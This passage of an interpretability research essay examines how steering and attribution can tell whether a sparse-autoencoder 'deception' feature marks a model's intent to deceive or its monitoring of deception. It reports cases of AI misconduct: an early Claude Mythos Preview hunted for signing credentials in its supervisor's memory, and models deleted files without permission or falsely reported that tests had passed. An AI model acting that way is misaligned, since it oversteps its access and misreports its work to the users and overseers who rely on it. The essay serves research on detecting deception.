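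Amplifying a feature shows whether it can produce an act. Suppressing the feature is a more relevant test of intending, because it shows whether the act depended on the feature on this occasion. The scam-email feature, which made Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam when researchers amplified it, has passed only the amplification test. If an act persists when a feature is suppressed, however, the result isn't conclusive, because other features may have the same effect.

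### The search for credentials

The most informative steering result comes from a coding session with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then inspected its supervising process, searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the supervisor's live memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active now and then throughout the session, and most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

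Anthropic had the model continue this transcript many times at different steering strengths, and a language model judged whether it persisted with the search. Suppressing the feature reduced the search, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the supervisor's process. Moderate amplification also reduced the search, but it did so by making the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to proceed.

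The feature seems to play a part in both producing the search and preventing it. Suppression alone would have pointed only to the first role, and amplification alone only to the second. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned act more common, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths. Anthropic mentions these cases without giving figures.

Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the content of a transgressive act and a negative connotation. At low strength, the content makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. At high strength, the connotation triggers guilt or refusal, which can override the act. Some invented numbers show how this could produce both patterns:

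| Feature | Model considers the search | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Unsteered | 70% | 10% | 63% |
| Moderately amplified | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strongly amplified | 95% | 90% | about 10% |

In this table, a little amplification makes the act more common if a transcript starts at the unsteered level, but any amplification makes it less common if the feature starts as strong as in the third row. This might explain why the credential search became less common with moderate amplification while other acts first became more common, although Anthropic doesn't propose this explanation.

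As evidence for the negative connotation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity for these three was only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length. The ten matches also aren't independent evidence, since hatred and rage presumably have similar directions. And hatred fits an attacker at least as well as it fits someone who disapproves of the attack.

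Another experiment supports the explanation better. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files, and resampled the model's behavior from just before that action. Adding directions for frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Negative emotion directions can therefore inhibit a transgressive act, though here they worked through deliberation and not necessarily through refusal. A direct test would remove the negative emotions from the "unsafe and risky code" direction and amplify what remains. On Anthropic's account, the model should then search more and refuse less often.

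The credential-hunting example involves recklessness rather than lying. Anthropic describes the dual role as a recurring pattern among features that correlate with overeager, deceptive or rule-violating actions, but gives no comparably detailed example for deception. If deception features work the same way, a single feature could be involved in both intending to deceive and monitoring for deception, and its role in a particular transcript would depend on how strongly it was active.

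### Estimating a feature's contribution

Unlike steering, attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a chosen output at the strength it actually had. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this.

The researchers consider how the probability of a completion C, which the model wrote in response to a prompt, would change if the activation along feature i's direction at one token were replaced with its average over many prompts. If C would become less probable, the feature was helping to produce it. They measure this with the log-loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability of C, so a higher loss means a less probable completion.

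They typically use an SAE with two million features, and testing each one separately would be too expensive. They therefore approximate the increase in loss by

δᵢ(t) = −(g(t)·dᵢ) × ((x(t) − m)·dᵢ)

where x(t) is the activation at token t, m is the average activation, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g(t) describes how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation. If the activation is 2 units above average along the feature's direction, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. Without the feature's contribution, the completion would be about 45% less probable.

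A feature needs both factors to score highly. The gradient alone would pick out features that could have made the completion more likely even if they were inactive, and activation alone would pick out features that had no influence on it.

To focus on one kind of behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also use the same prompt to sample a completion C′ that doesn't show the behaviour, and subtract the attribution of C′ from that of C. The activations on the prompt are identical for both completions, so the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. Two features with the same activation can therefore score very differently.

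The researchers applied this to 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each set, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference and tested them by steering. They compared these with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. More of the features selected by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. A difference in activation is therefore a useful clue to what drives the behaviour, but a worse one than a difference in attribution.

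### The user's tokens and the assistant's tokens

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average their scores over the whole prompt. But since the method gives a score for every token, researchers could also add up the scores for each speaker s:

Aᵢ(s) = sum over the tokens t of s of [δᵢ(t) for C − δᵢ(t) for C′]

In the example of the tests, the text before the reply includes the user's request and the assistant's private reasoning. C could be "All tests passed" and C′ "I haven't run the tests". Suppose a deception feature gives these invented results:

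| Tokens | Mean activation | Contribution to the lie over the honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Assistant's reasoning | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The feature is more active on the user's tokens, but nearly all of its contribution comes from the assistant's reasoning, where it raises the odds of the lie over the honest reply about fourfold. This would support intending. If the assistant's figure were −1.4, the feature would have favoured the honest reply by the same factor, as expected of an honesty check that the model overrode.

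However, if the user asked the assistant to lie, earlier layers may already have carried that information to the assistant's tokens, and the method would attribute it to the assistant.

The formula also works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual strength and its average. This assumption can fail badly for a feature with a dual role. At the strength where the misaligned act is most common, a slight change in either direction has almost no effect, so the attribution is close to zero, even though removing the feature might nearly eliminate the act. Researchers should therefore confirm important attributions by actually changing the feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using completions the model wrote itself, but if the model always lies in a given situation, there is no honest completion to compare.

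Steering usually doesn't distinguish between speakers either. In the Mythos Preview experiments, Anthropic added directions at every token position, so the results don't show whether a feature's effect came from steering the user's tokens or the assistant's.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) targets the sentence in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving. In one example, the model is guiding an explorer through a maze and considers several ways to delay them. It commits when it concludes that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable", a move that leads away from the shortest path. The researchers compute the difference between honest and deceptive activations over such sentences at selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). They add this difference at the same heads while the model writes, and measure how often it deceives.

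A similar experiment could suppress a deception feature only on the user's tokens, only on the assistant's reasoning before the commitment, or only after the commitment. If suppressing it before the commitment prevented the lie and suppressing it on the user's tokens didn't, the feature's activity on the assistant's tokens would be much better evidence of intending to deceive.

### Influence without a plan

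A feature can cause a deceptive act without representing a plan to deceive. In the experiment on destructive actions, steering with the directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. These directions were also more active than usual shortly before destructive actions in unsteered sessions. They have a causal effect and the right timing, but representing relaxation is not the same as planning to delete someone's files. Showing that a feature marks an intention to deceive therefore requires evidence both that it represents the deception and that it contributes to the deceptive act.

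Representing an act as wrong isn't enough either. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its activations indicated that it was aware they were transgressive. This awareness could have been an objection the model overrode.

Some features influence several kinds of behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same feature had the largest attribution difference in both of their case studies. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They call it the "provocative" feature because amplifying it produced aggressive and incendiary text. The passages that activated it most were political arguments, so a label based on them would have given little indication of either effect. A supposed deception feature could similarly increase lying by making the model more dramatic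 or more eager to please.

One remedy is to look at both what activates a component and what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, select individual neurons this way and report that they steer models about as well as trained methods do. It also helps to choose a task in which different functions would lead to different answers. In the reply inversion task, for example, steering towards refusal mostly left the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

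### Side effects and random controls

Strong steering can stop a model from lying just by damaging its ability to write a coherent report, whether true or false. In an earlier study of feature steering, Anthropic tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and found that capabilities held up between −5 and 5 but degraded significantly outside that range.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how easily such effects can be misread. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, they steered a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer, and at strong amplification none did. At half that strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. An apparently similar rise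 and fall in another feature's effect came from the text breaking down. The usual checks for repetition and abnormal length missed some of the damage, flagging no text as degenerate even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

This matters for the credential search, where the effect also reversed as steering got stronger. Anthropic says that the refusals appeared well before the output degraded, and a model that stops and explains why a task is unsafe is evidently still coherent. But for this experiment, Anthropic doesn't describe a control that steers the model in random directions, which would show how much of the decline in searching comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

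Random directions also do damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations as much as their features did, and these reduced the variety of words by a third. Suppressing three features at once did a different kind of damage. 7 of 72 completions contained placeholder text in place of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions. When the researchers suppressed any one of the three alone, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a soup recipe. An experiment that suppresses several deception features together should therefore also check whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

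The choice of control also determines what a comparison can show. Lim and colleagues found that suppressing the two best-connected features in their secret-word experiment made the model reveal the word in 100% of the cases where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs. But those pairs came from the same list of deception features, which the researchers had chosen because steering them changed an answer. The comparison therefore shows that the two features are unusually influential among deception features, but it doesn't test whether deception features have more influence than arbitrary ones. The researchers also suppressed each feature by subtracting five times its original strength, which made its value negative instead of just switching it off.

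Steering results may not carry over to later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also found no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how its activation changed during that stage. A feature that promotes deception in one version could have a different effect in the next, even if it is active in the same places.

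### An example in odds

The two kinds of evidence can be combined in a calculation. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in a certain kind of transcript, the odds that the assistant is intending to deceive, as opposed to only monitoring for deception, are 1 to 9, or 10%. A deception feature is active on the assistant's tokens with probability 0.9 if the assistant is intending and 0.6 if it is only monitoring. When the feature is active, the odds become

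(1 × 0.9) : (9 × 0.6) = 0.9 : 5.4 = 1 : 6

which is a probability of about 14%. The feature detects 90% of the cases of intending, but it hardly changes the conclusion because it is also active in most cases of monitoring.

Now the researchers run a causal test. They suppress the feature on the assistant's tokens and check whether deception falls by more than it does with random directions. Suppose this happens with probability 0.8 under intending and 0.1 under monitoring. If the test is independent of the activation evidence, a positive result changes the odds to

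(1 × 0.8) : (6 × 0.1) = 0.8 : 0.6 = 4 : 3

or about 57%. The causal test multiplies the odds by 8, while the activation multiplied them by only 1.5. If deception doesn't fall, the odds become (1 × 0.2) : (6 × 0.9), and the probability is about 4%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because suppressing a feature is unlikely to have much effect if the feature was inactive. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 should therefore come from cases where the feature was active. Researchers also cannot repeat the test with a nearly identical feature and multiply by 8 again. That would give 91%, but most of the increase would come from counting the same evidence twice.

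The figure of 0.1 may also be too low. The credential search suggests that suppressing a feature with a dual role can stop an act by keeping the model from thinking of it, even if the feature also helps the model recognise the act as unsafe. If monitoring features passed the causal test with probability 0.4, a positive result would raise the probability only to 25%. Researchers could estimate how often monitoring features pass by running the test on model organisms whose intentions they are reasonably confident they know.

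### Patterns of results

The table applies to steering that leaves the text coherent. Any effect it lists should also be larger than the effect of steering along random directions.

| Result | Reading it favours | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression reduces deception, and amplification increases it without refusals | Intending | The feature changes tone or role-play, and lying changes with it |
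| Amplification leads to refusals or admissions, and suppression increases deception | Monitoring | Steering changes the tendency to refuse, not the assessment of deception |
| Both reduce deception, amplification through refusals and suppression through ordinary honest behaviour | A dual role | Both disturb the model in ways that coherence checks miss |
| Moderate amplification increases deception, and strong amplification leads to refusals | A dual role | The feature has unrelated effects at different strengths |
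| Amplification increases deception, but suppression changes nothing | The feature can cause deception but may not have done so here | Other features took over when researchers suppressed this one |
| Neither has an effect | The feature marks the topic or registers the act | Several features share the same function |
| The feature's contribution to the lie comes mainly from the user's tokens | The assistant is following a deceptive request | The assistant's plan is in another feature or layer |
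| The feature is equally active in another model that reads the same words | Recognition of deception in the text | Both models have the same deceptive aim |
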